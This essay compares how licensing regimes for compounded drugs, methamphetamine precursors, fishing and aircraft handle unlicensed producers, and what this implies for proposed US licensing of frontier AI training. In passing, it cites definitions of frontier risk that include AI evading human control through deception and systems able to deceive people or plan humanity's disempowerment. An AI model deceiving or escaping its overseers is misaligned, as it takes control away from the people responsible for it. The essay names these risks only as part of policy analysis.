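# How licensing regimes have dealt with unlicensed and underground producers, and what carries over to frontier AI

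## Licences, unlicensed producers and the proposals for AI

A licensing regime forbids an activity to anyone who lacks prior permission from an authority. Pharmacies, fishing fleets, aircraft and the makers of controlled drugs all come under such regimes, and in each industry some people operate without permission. Researchers and legislators have also proposed licences for developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. If such a proposal became law, somebody might still train one of these systems without a licence.

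Product standards and liability rules are gentler tools than licences. A product standard sets requirements for the finished good, so anyone may make toasters, and inspectors check the ones in the shops. A liability rule makes a producer pay for harm after it happens, if a victim sues. A licensing requirement applies earlier than either, making it illegal to produce without permission even if the product is good and nobody is hurt. For example, a person who mixes a flawless medicine for sale without a pharmacy licence still breaks the law.

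Licensing lets an authority act early, but only against producers it knows about. The authority has its licence holders' addresses, can inspect their premises and can threaten to withdraw their licences. It has no records of anyone else, and there may never be a faulty product or an injured customer to lead it to them. It therefore needs other tools to find and stop producers who never apply. These tools, called levers here, are control of the inputs to production, detection, punishment and exclusion from a market.

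### Four kinds of unlicensed producer

An unlicensed producer is anyone who carries on an activity that requires a licence without having one. These producers operate in quite different ways, and a measure that works against one kind can be useless against another.

Some unlicensed operators hide, while others defy the regime openly. A cook who makes methamphetamine in a rented farmhouse conceals the whole activity, but the police face few legal obstacles once they find the farmhouse. After New York State legalised cannabis in 2021, well over a thousand unlicensed shops opened in New York City, many with bright signs over the door. They were easy to find, but closing them required new legal powers.

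A third sort of producer works from abroad. A trawler's owner can register the ship in a country outside a region's fishing agreements, then fish there on the high seas. Officials nearby may know the ship's name and position but have no power to board it. Other producers exceed the limits of an exemption. Pharmacies can compound medicines, which means preparing them to meet a patient's particular need, without the approval that a manufactured drug requires. The New England Compounding Center, whose contaminated injections killed dozens of people in 2012, held a pharmacy licence but shipped drugs in bulk as a manufacturer would.

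An AI developer could fit any of these descriptions. It could rent computers through shell companies, publish a model in open defiance of a licensing rule, move to a country without one, or describe a commercial project as exempt research.

### The four industries

In the United States, state boards of pharmacy license the pharmacies that compound drugs, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves manufactured drugs. Since 2013, compounders have also been able to register with the FDA as outsourcing facilities, which may supply hospitals in bulk if they follow the quality rules for drug factories. Unlicensed producers in this field are usually businesses with a real pharmacy licence that make large batches without prescriptions for named patients, or sell copies of approved drugs.

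Methamphetamine and fentanyl, both made in clandestine laboratories, are also legal medicines in the United States, where the Drug Enforcement Administration registers the few companies that may make them. All other production is unlicensed, from a few grams cooked out of cold tablets to the output of industrial sites in Mexico. All of it depends on precursors, the chemicals from which a drug is made, and many of these also have lawful uses.

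A coastal state licenses fishing within 200 nautical miles of its shore. On the high seas, a vessel needs authorisation from its flag state, the country where it is registered, and regional bodies set catch limits that member states share out. Illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing covers catches that break these rules, go unreported, or come from waters where no effective rules apply. Vessels that fish this way may change names and flags. Some become "dark vessels" by no longer broadcasting their position on public tracking systems, and some move their catch at sea onto ships carrying legal fish. Moving the catch this way is a form of laundering, which means passing off unlicensed goods as a licensed producer's output.

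Aircraft are an unusual case because the unlawful act is flying rather than producing something. National aviation authorities, such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States, register each aircraft, certify that it is fit to fly and license its pilot. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, aircraft on international flights must carry nationality and registration marks. The typical unlicensed flight is by a small plane carrying cocaine to a dirt airstrip, with a false tail number and its transponder off. More recently, it may be by an unregistered drone.

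### Frontier models, training runs and compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A developer starts with random weights and uses a program to adjust them slightly, many times, so that the model gets better at predicting a collection of text, code and images. This computation is called the training run, and for the largest models it takes weeks or months in a data centre, a building full of specialised chips.

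*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert to design and make a biological weapon, and evading human control through deception. The definition includes models not yet known to have such capabilities. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so the paper proposes safeguards that apply before anyone knows what a model can do.

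The remaining problem is how to define in advance which models the rules cover. The usual answer is compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in real training. At that training rate, a run of 10^25 operations needs about 290,000 chip-days, or about 3,200 chips working for three months. A run of 10^26 needs ten times as many chip-days. Newer chips are faster, so fewer are needed for the same work.

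A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a rule applies, either to a single training run or to a facility with the capacity for one. It suits a licensing authority because a developer can calculate the compute before training starts but can observe the model's capabilities only afterwards. The measure is still rough. Anderljung and colleagues offer it as an initial way to identify the models that matter, and warn that good data and new algorithms can also produce leading performance.

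The argument for licensing the training of AI models, rather than waiting to license the finished product, is that some of the danger arises before release. A thief could steal the model, or its developer could put it to harmful use in-house. *Catching Bugs*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites the Federal Select Agent Program as a precedent for licensing at the development stage. Under that programme, American laboratories must register with the government before they may hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The same reasoning applies there, since a virus can escape from a laboratory whether or not the laboratory sells anything. The paper also draws on the programme to warn that regulating by checklist has pitfalls when the aim is to reduce risk.

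### Where AI licensing stands in December 2026

No country appears to require a licence to train a frontier model. The European Union and China have the nearest rules, but neither requires developers to get permission before training. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and to assess and reduce its risks. China requires companies to complete security assessments and filings before they offer many generative AI services to the public.

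The United States has no federal licensing statute for AI, but the executive branch is already involved in releases. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed this winter that advanced models should need approval before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that his bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They also report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

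The most far-reaching bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538, from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It combines a permanent ban, a pause and a licensing regime, each of which would affect unlicensed producers differently.

The bill bans superintelligence, and nobody could get a licence for it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their own bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include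 the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Such traits may show up only when someone tests the finished model, so a developer could break this part of the law unintentionally.

The pause covers advanced AI, which the bill's section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules in place. Until then, no one could lawfully carry out such a training run, so anyone who did would be an unlicensed producer.

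After the pause, the department would license companies by issuing charters, and no company could lawfully develop or sell advanced AI without one, Stan writes. Roll Call adds that firms would have to submit plans before development and win final approval before public deployment. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the bill's text would also require AI laboratories to give the department's secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, and would let the secretary move the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology changes. The figure of 10^25 is therefore probably a starting point. The access clause would let the department closely inspect companies it already knows about, but would be less useful against a data centre whose operator had never contacted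 it.

The bill relies on penalties to deal with that operator. Individuals who violate or try to circumvent the pause or the bans face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that normally means forced dissolution. Wilkins also found that the bill would ban individual employees from working in the industry for ten years. The sponsors also want international agreements and export controls to prevent the development of superintelligence in other countries.

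The other American proposals are milder, and most would not restrict training. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and provide code, training data and weights on request, and nobody could deploy a system unless its developer complied. The fine for a breach would be at least $1 million a day.

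S. 2938 differs from a licence in that it sets no pass mark. A developer that cooperates fully may release its model even if the model does badly in the tests. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of a covered system for use in commerce. Such a person would have to cooperate from that point but would not need permission. "Deploy" means giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so the ban on deployment would not apply to a firm that kept its model for its own use. Licensing was evidently a possible next step, because within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing requirements and proposals for automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing.

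Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a regime of published model information, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with coverage tied to how much a developer spends on AI research and development. This spending test exempts small firms and would presumably exempt a small clandestine developer too. Trahan has since put forward a revised version, which Hashim and colleagues group with Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, as proposals under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run evaluations and the government could block dangerous models.

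A Senate draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would have worked in a similar way. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The senators had published no text, and the talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

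| Proposal | Permission to train | Permission to release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | Yes, through a charter; none available during the pause | Yes | Unveiled September 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | None reported | Yes | New in December 2026 |
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | No | No, but the developer must take part in testing | Sent to committee September 2025 |
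| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced | None reported | None reported; audits and reports | Introduced July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | None reported | Government may block | Under discussion December 2026 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | None reported | Government may block | Stalled September 2026 |

Only H.R. 10538 would clearly make it an offence to train a frontier model without permission. Its prospects are uncertain. In September, ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won control of the next Congress, and Wilkins wrote in November that the bill was gaining momentum, though moderate Democrats had yet to commit themselves. All these bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have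 to reintroduce them.

### Six views and four questions

People disagree about how to deal with unlicensed producers, and each of six views is supported by at least one industry's record.

- Control the inputs. Governments have restricted the chemicals that clandestine drug laboratories need, and a producer who cannot get the materials cannot produce.
- Close the markets. Ports and importing countries have refused illegally caught fish, on the theory that a catch nobody will buy is not worth taking.
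- Register and track everything. Aircraft and ships carry identities and broadcast their positions, which makes the ones that do neither stand out.
- Seize and punish. Navies and air forces have taken or destroyed fishing boats and drug planes.
- Offer a legal route that producers can live with. The outsourcing facility was an attempt to bring bulk drug compounders inside the law.
- Expect production to move. On this view a strict regime causes displacement, the movement of illegal production to another place, method or product. Casar has already met a version of the argument: Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

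How far these records apply to AI depends on four questions. One is whether governments can control AI chips better than they have controlled drug chemicals. If a few firms dominate a step in the supply chain that developers cannot easily avoid, the case for controlling inputs is stronger for AI than it was for methamphetamine. Another is whether anyone can find an unlicensed training run, since governments cannot track or punish a producer until someone has located it.

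The case for closing markets to unlicensed developers depends on whether they need customers and a country to work in. A fishing company has to land and sell its catch, while a developer might use a model privately or give it away. An AI regime may also be able to tolerate less unlicensed production. Fisheries survive some poaching, and a drug policy that halves supply counts as a great success, but if a single unlicensed model could do catastrophic harm, a measure that stops nine producers in ten may not be enough.

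## The case for controlling inputs, from clandestine drug labs

A producer who avoids the licensing authority still has to buy materials, often from a lawful business with a known address. Supporters of input control want the authority to start with that seller. By monitoring and restricting sales of those materials, the authority can limit production at sites it has never located.

Most of the evidence comes from methamphetamine. In the 1990s and 2000s, its American producers relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, the active ingredients of common asthma and cold remedies. Even small producers needed one or the other, and only large chemical plants could make them. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reports that the Oregonian newspaper counted just nine such plants in the world. Production of these ingredients was therefore a chokepoint, a step in a supply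 chain that few firms control and producers cannot easily avoid.

### From the factory to the shop counter

Precursor control starts with two tables of chemicals that illegal drug makers use, set out in the 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking, which nearly every country has joined. A commission of UN member states votes on additions, with advice from the International Narcotics Control Board, an expert body that monitors the drug treaties. Once a chemical is added, or "scheduled", governments must monitor its trade, seize consignments bound for illegal laboratories and warn one another of suspicious shipments, but scheduling does not ban the chemical.

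Each country then sets rules for the businesses that handle listed chemicals. American companies that make, import or distribute the most tightly controlled chemicals must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which can refuse or revoke a registration. This is in effect a second licensing regime, one step up the supply chain. It lets the DEA know which wholesalers may sell the ingredients for methamphetamine even if it doesn't know who is making the drug.

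Those wholesalers must keep records of what they buy and sell, which investigators can use to trace a laboratory's supplier. In one case the DEA matched the lot number on bottles from a clandestine laboratory to bottles that one distributor had bought. Inspectors with a warrant found more than 41 million doses of pseudoephedrine in stock at the firm in July 2000. The firm's records showed that it had bought over 1.3 million bottles in about two and a half years.

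Sellers must also report suspicious orders, such as those for extraordinary quantities or with odd methods of payment. A wholesaler can often spot these before any investigator because it knows how much an ordinary pharmacy buys. In a notice to the trade, *Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products are used in Illicit Methamphetamine Manufacture*, the DEA reminds companies to know their customers. The DEA can immediately suspend a supplier that ignores these duties. Agents served one company's president with an immediate suspension order after seizing several tons of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, in what the DEA called the largest domestic seizure of its kind since 1995.

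Importers must notify the government at least 15 days before a large shipment, which leaves time to stop it. The DEA once suspended a 3,000-kilogram shipment of ephedrine from India because products from the buyer's earlier imports had turned up at illegal laboratories and dump sites. Some countries also require a permit for each shipment, or cap total imports. Mexico began cutting its pseudoephedrine imports to match lawful demand in late 2005.

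The last set of rules applies to shoppers, and *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) describes the American version. A customer may buy no more than 3.6 grams of ephedrine or pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams a month, and must show photo identification. The shop must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet and record the buyer's name and address in a logbook. Sellers also have paperwork to file. In a case described in DEA's *Nutritional Supplement Chain Reaches Settlement In Connection With Drug Diversion* (2015), the government alleged that a New England retailer had sold ephedrine online above the cap, without certifying itself to the DEA or sending in monthly sales reports.

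### Seventeen years of closing gaps

Congress built this system in stages, starting with the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988, which introduced record keeping and advance notice of imports. The act covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine as bulk powder but not as tablets, so illegal producers bought tablets. The Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act of 1993, which took effect in 1995, extended the rules to tablets with ephedrine as their only active ingredient and gave the DEA more power over suppliers.

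Tablets that combined the chemical with another medicine remained exempt until the Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act of 1996, which made an exception for blister packs. The Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act of 2000 cut the largest permitted purchase from 24 grams to 9 but kept the blister-pack exception. By then many small laboratories were making methamphetamine from cold medicine sold in ordinary shops. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted those sales, and the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 limited them nationwide from 2006.

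*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013 draft, published 2014) observes that each federal law before 2005 led producers to switch to a source that remained unregulated. Congress took 17 years to close the gaps it had left in 1988. In *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Used in Illicit Methamphetamine Manufacture* (2025), the DEA reminded sellers that ephedrine and pseudoephedrine now count as controlled in every form.

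### When bulk supplies failed

In mid-1995 the federal government closed large suppliers whose chemicals were reaching illegal laboratories. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, tracked prices, hospital records and arrests before and after the closures. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for drug treatment by 35% and felony methamphetamine arrests by 50%. Methamphetamine use among people arrested for any offence fell by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

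Most of these effects were temporary. The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests took longer, approaching their old levels within 18 months. For much of that time, customers were presumably paying the usual price for a heavily diluted drug, which would explain why hospital admissions stayed lower after the price had recovered.

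A general change in drug use or hospital practice is unlikely to explain the fall. Hospital admissions for cannabis, heroin and cocaine did not change over the same period, according to a systematic review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025).

James Cunningham, Lon-Mu Liu and colleagues studied the federal laws themselves in twelve papers that Giommoni reviews. They modelled monthly data, such as hospital admissions, allowing for trend and seasonal swings, and tested whether the level shifted when a law took effect. In most of the papers they also checked other drugs or neighbouring states, which the law should not have affected. The table gives their results for methamphetamine.

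| Law | In force | Level of trade | Hospital admissions, California | Purity, continental US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act | November 1989 | Wholesale | Down 35% | Down 17 points |
| Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act | August 1995 | Mainly wholesale | Down 48% | Down 68 points |
| Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act, first phase | October 1996 | Mainly retail | No change | No change |
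| Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act, second phase | October 1997 | Wholesale | Down 53% | Down 29 points |
| Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act | October 2001 | Retail | Not measured | No change |

Sharp falls followed the three laws that restricted what large producers were buying, but the two aimed mainly at retail products had no such effect. Nonnemaker, Engelen and Shive (2011), in *Are methamphetamine precursor control laws effective tools to fight the methamphetamine epidemic?*, even linked the later of those two to purer and cheaper methamphetamine.

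The August 1995 result is hard to interpret because that law took effect only months after the government closed the suppliers. Cunningham's team found almost the same drop in purity and in Californian hospital admissions as Dobkin and Nicosia did. The two teams were probably measuring the same event and attributing it to different causes, so nobody can say how much the law would have achieved without the closures.

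A closure in Mexico gives a cleaner comparison. In March 2007 Mexican authorities closed a pharmaceutical company suspected of importing pseudoephedrine illegally and seized more than $200 million in cash. Giommoni and colleagues report that admissions for methamphetamine treatment then fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas, and that the share of Americans who had used the drug in the past year fell by 35%. Six months after the closure, Mexico began requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine at pharmacies, but this had no measurable effect in either country.

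Reviews that pool such studies reach similar conclusions. In 2011, McKetin and colleagues reviewed ten studies from North America and found that seven of 15 interventions had reduced methamphetamine supply or use, by between 12% and 77%. Two of the largest reductions followed the closure of rogue companies. Giommoni and colleagues updated that work with 26 studies of 37 interventions and judged 14 of the interventions effective. These included both company closures and five of the ten wholesale rules, but only seven of the 25 retail rules. Several of those seven reduced the number of laboratories without any sign that people used less of the drug.

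### When shops limited sales

The state laws of 2004 to 2006 are the best test of retail control because they took effect at different times. Dobkin and colleagues compared the change in each state after its law took effect with the change over the same months in states that had not yet acted, adjusting for each state's own trend. They found that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, a figure given in both the draft and the published abstract. In the draft, this amounts to about five fewer discoveries a month, from an average of 14.

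Drug use did not fall when the number of laboratories did. The share of employees who tested positive in workplace drug screening hardly changed, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a change of more than a tenth. Hospital drug tests and drug arrests showed no clear change either, though those estimates were less precise. Methamphetamine cost about $49 a gram before the laws, and the price changed by less than $3.

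The size of the laboratories accounts for part of the gap. Discoveries of laboratories that could make between two and eight ounces at a time fell by 54%. Discoveries of the largest laboratories fell by 22%, which was not statistically significant. After weighting the laboratories by capacity, Dobkin and colleagues estimated that production within a state fell by about 26%, and imports from Mexico seem to have replaced the lost production.

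These figures count only the laboratories that police found, and the new logbooks may have helped police find them, since some forces visited people whose names kept recurring. If so, the actual number of laboratories fell by more than 36%. For example, if the number of laboratories halved while the chance of finding each one rose by a tenth, discoveries would fall by only 45%.

*Drug Control* (2013), a report by Congress's investigative arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that laboratory incidents fell nationwide through 2007 and then rose again. Producers had changed their methods and how they got pseudoephedrine. Some now relied on "smurfing", or recruiting other people to buy up to the legal limit (Houck, *GAO Report Assesses State Approaches to Control Pseudoephedrine*, 2013). Many states had adopted electronic systems that track purchases across pharmacies. The GAO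 concluded that these systems helped enforce the limits but did not reduce laboratory incidents, according to Drug Store News' *GAO issues report on the impact PSE sales restrictions have on meth* (2013).

Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription. In Oregon, where the requirement began in July 2006, James Cunningham's team found no effect on laboratory seizures. But shop rules had already cut seizures by 47% the year before, and few laboratories were left. Mississippi's shop rules cut seizures by 63% in 2005, and its prescription requirement cut them by another 50% in 2010, with no similar change in nearby states.

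Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2014) tested the Mississippi rule differently in *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs*. They compared Mississippi with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before the law. They estimated that seizures fell 77% relative to that comparison, a figure Giommoni and colleagues cite from the published version. The price of methamphetamine did not change, so the drug was probably as easy to buy as before.

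Oregon's later experience fits this pattern. Police there seized nine laboratories in 2014, 95% fewer than in 2005, according to the Washington Examiner's *Oregon bill would legalize over the counter ephedrine*. Yet deaths from methamphetamine had been rising for 15 years. Between 2015 and 2017, methamphetamine and similar stimulants killed 412 people in the state, about 100 more than heroin.

### Why a few suppliers mattered more than many shoppers

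Large and small producers bought their ingredients in different places. A limit on packets of cold tablets seriously hinders someone who cooks a few grams at a time, but not someone who buys by the drum. The DEA estimated that laboratories with a capacity below ten pounds supplied 35% of the methamphetamine that Americans consumed in 2004. Even if retail rules had closed all of these laboratories, about two thirds of the supply would have remained.

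Bulk trade is also much easier to supervise. The 3,000-kilogram shipment that the DEA suspended contained roughly as much ephedrine as 300,000 shoppers could lawfully buy in a month. To stop the same quantity at the counter, pharmacists would have to distinguish members of smurfing rings from ordinary customers, when both stay under the limit and say they have a cold.

In at least one case, however, wholesale records were more useful for tracing diversion than for preventing it. The distributor with 41 million doses in stock had bought from six suppliers over two and a half years before inspectors visited, and a bottle at a laboratory led them there.

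### What lawful buyers paid

Wholesale rules mostly burden companies that deal in chemicals, while retail rules burden anyone who needs a decongestant. Researchers have measured this burden on consumers poorly. Dobkin and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully characterised it, and the GAO called the effect of prescription rules on consumers unclear.

The boldest estimate comes from a study of a national prescription requirement backed by the trade association for makers of over-the-counter medicines and summarised in Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013). The study predicted that use of pseudoephedrine products would fall by 83% and that about 60 million people would not seek treatment for colds or allergies. It also predicted that states would lose $219 million in tax over ten years, which is a small sum when split among so many states. The association's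 members had sales to protect, so the 60 million may well be too high, but having to see a doctor to get a decongestant is plainly a large burden.

Some of the harm from these controls is easy to overlook. Many manufacturers replaced pseudoephedrine with a decongestant that shops could keep on open shelves, but in 2023 an FDA advisory panel concluded that the replacement does not work at the usual oral dose. Millions of customers had apparently been buying a remedy with no effect. The controls may also have increased crime. One study in Giommoni and colleagues' review linked the state sales limits to increases of about 3% in theft, burglary and serious assault.

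These costs have to be weighed against the harms of home laboratories, which catch fire and leave toxic waste behind. Dobkin and colleagues count the 36% reduction as a success for that reason alone, even though drug use stayed the same. That reduction seems to justify making buyers show identification for a packet of tablets. The prescription rules are harder to defend, at least in Oregon, where ordinary shop rules had already removed most of the laboratories. Oregon and Mississippi have both since given up their prescription rules. KOIN, a Portland television station, reported in 2021 that Oregon would return to tracked sales from January 2022 and that Mississippi's legislature had just repealed its requirement.

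### When input control worked

Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the success of 1995 to "a highly concentrated input supply market" (quoted in *It's hard to change a market*, on Adam Shostack's blog). They doubted that governments could repeat it with cocaine or heroin, whose supplies are less centralised.

James Cunningham's team later reported large effects for both heroin and cocaine. The 1988 act also covered a chemical that heroin producers need, and after it took effect the US price of heroin rose by 93% and its purity fell by 40%. The disruption lasted between two and five years. In 2006 the United States restricted a chemical used to process cocaine. The price of cocaine then doubled, the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, and the effects lasted at least seven years.

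If these results are right, precursor control is among the most effective drug policies anyone has tried. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher, said the cocaine study must be either the most important drug policy paper of the century or wrong. Giommoni gives two reasons for caution. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from Colombian fields to American streets, yet prices and purity appeared to respond at once. Colombia also changed its strategy in 2006, and by 2009 it was seizing 60% more cocaine and closing 26% more laboratories, which might explain much of the shortage. The American methamphetamine results from the 1990s are more secure because two teams found them independently.

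Giommoni and colleagues conclude that the successful measures all took away an ingredient that producers could not do without. The measures had to cover the right product. In 2005 the United States restricted mixtures that contained the heroin chemical, but heroin producers had been buying the chemical pure, and neither the price nor the purity of heroin changed.

Input controls also worked for longer where producers had few alternatives. Methamphetamine makers can change their ingredients and move their premises fairly easily, and most disruptions to their trade lasted between four months and two years. Heroin and cocaine makers are less flexible, which may be why the apparent effects on them lasted longer.

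Controls also need to cover neighbouring countries. The Czech Republic restricted sales of cold medicines in 2009, when its market had many small producers. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found no reduction in arrests or in non-fatal poisonings. Organised groups had moved into the trade and bought their supplies in nearby countries with looser rules.

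Giommoni and colleagues found no study that examined enforcement in depth, so the effect of a rule itself is hard to separate from the effect of frequent inspections. The newest measure in their review dates from 2010, and none of the 26 studies covers fentanyl. Since 2010, suppliers have increasingly sold "designer precursors", chemicals created to fall outside the official lists. An authority that wants to control inputs today therefore has to extend its list about as fast as producers find substitutes.

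## The case for closing markets, from illegal fishing

An illegal trawler needs the same diesel, nets, ice and crew as a lawful one, and almost any port supplies them to both. Regulators therefore have no key ingredient to restrict, as they do with ephedrine for methamphetamine. Patrols also have difficulty catching the boats at work, so supporters of market closure start with the sale. If ports turn the catch away and importers refuse to buy it, the voyage is no longer profitable.

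Closing markets can make illegal fishing unprofitable even if some buyers still take the catch. Suppose a voyage costs $1.5 million and brings back 400 tonnes of fish worth $5 a kilogram, or $2 million. If buyers pay 30% less for fish without papers, the catch sells for $1.4 million and the owner loses $100,000. This works only if someone can tell illegal fish from legal fish once both are in a freezer.

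### Why the high seas are hard to police

A coastal state can board a fishing vessel in its own waters and arrest the crew. On the high seas, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea leaves almost all authority over a ship to its flag state, so a patrol usually needs that state's consent to board. The main exceptions are ships without a nationality and unbroken chases that begin in a coastal state's own waters.

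Some flag states have little interest in enforcement. A flag of convenience is the flag of a country that registers foreign-owned ships, typically for a small fee and with few checks. *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* (Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila, 2026) lists lower taxes, insurance fees and labour costs among its attractions, along with escape from regional quotas. Changing a ship's name and flag often, known as "flag-hopping", also helps its owner evade investigators.

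Finding the owner can be as hard as finding the ship. Ghana reserves its fishing licences for domestic companies and bars foreigners from owning trawlers under its flag, but Chinese companies use Ghanaian front companies to own many of the trawlers that work there.

Even when a case succeeds, the penalty is usually too small to deter anyone. Le Billon and colleagues cite a 2006 study, led by Rashid Sumaila, that compared the profits of illegal fishing with the fines an owner could expect to pay. Even if authorities detected one offence in five, fines would have had to rise 24-fold to make the business unprofitable. At more realistic detection rates of 5 to 10%, fines would have had to be 74 to 173 times higher. Many owners treat fines as a running cost. In the late 1990s, some owners whose ships were caught fishing illegally in the Southern Ocean abandoned them and bought new ones.

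### How much of the catch is illegal

Nobody records illegal catch, so researchers have to infer it. Agnew, Pearce and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating the Worldwide Extent of Illegal Fishing*, made the first worldwide estimate by reviewing 54 countries and the high seas. They estimated illegal catch at 11 to 26 million tonnes a year, between an eighth and a third of everything caught at sea. The problem was worst in West Africa, where the total catch was about 40% larger than the reported catch. Illegal fishing was more common where governance was weak.

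Le Billon and colleagues have since estimated something narrower, the illicit trade in wild-caught seafood. They began with other researchers' reconstructions of unreported catch and assumed that a certain share of it entered trade.

| Period | What the estimate covers | Million tonnes a year | Value a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | Illegal and unreported catch (Agnew and colleagues) | 11 to 26 | $10 billion to $23.5 billion |
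| 2005–2014 | Illicit trade (Le Billon and colleagues) | 7.7 to 14 | $8.9 billion to $17.2 billion |
| 2015–2019 | Illicit trade (Le Billon and colleagues) | 8.4 to 15.4 | $6.2 billion to $12.2 billion |

The later rows measure something different from the first, so the drop between them is not evidence of progress. The tonnage of illicit trade rose by about a tenth between the two periods, far less than the uncertainty in either figure. Total unreported catch does seem to have declined since the mid-1990s. Le Billon and colleagues point out that this could mean that illegal fishing has fallen, or that owners are falsely reporting more illegal fish as legal.

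Research on the amount of illegal catch is limited. *Review of Studies Estimating IUU Fishing and the Methodologies Utilized*, written for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gathered 89 studies and reports, only 44 of which estimated that amount. Satellite radar has since detected so many fishing vessels missing from public tracking systems that the true total may be higher than previously thought. The global total is too uncertain to judge whether a measure worked, so individual fisheries provide better evidence.

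### Blacklists, catch documents and port controls

Regional fisheries bodies keep lists of ships they have found fishing illegally. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), through which governments manage fishing in the Southern Ocean, was early to do this and set up a formal listing procedure in 1997. CCAMLR members may not license a listed ship to fish in the area or let their own vessels exchange fish with it, and they generally have to keep it out of their ports. Listing also lowers a ship's resale value.

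Listing has two weaknesses. The first is that members have to agree on each addition, and some have an interest in refusing. Österblom and Bodin (2012), in *Global Cooperation among Diverse Organizations to Reduce Illegal Fishing*, note that some CCAMLR members were themselves flag or port states for the illegal fleet, or had citizens among its owners and crews. Campaign groups, which had no diplomatic relations to protect, drew up the forerunner of the official list. The second is that the list names ships, and an owner can rename or replace a ship.

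Catch documents apply to the fish instead. CCAMLR introduced the first such scheme in 1999, for toothfish. Officials issue a document for each catch when it comes ashore, and that document must accompany the fish. An exporter who sells part of the catch needs a further document that refers to the original. Member countries turn away any toothfish that arrives without the required documents.

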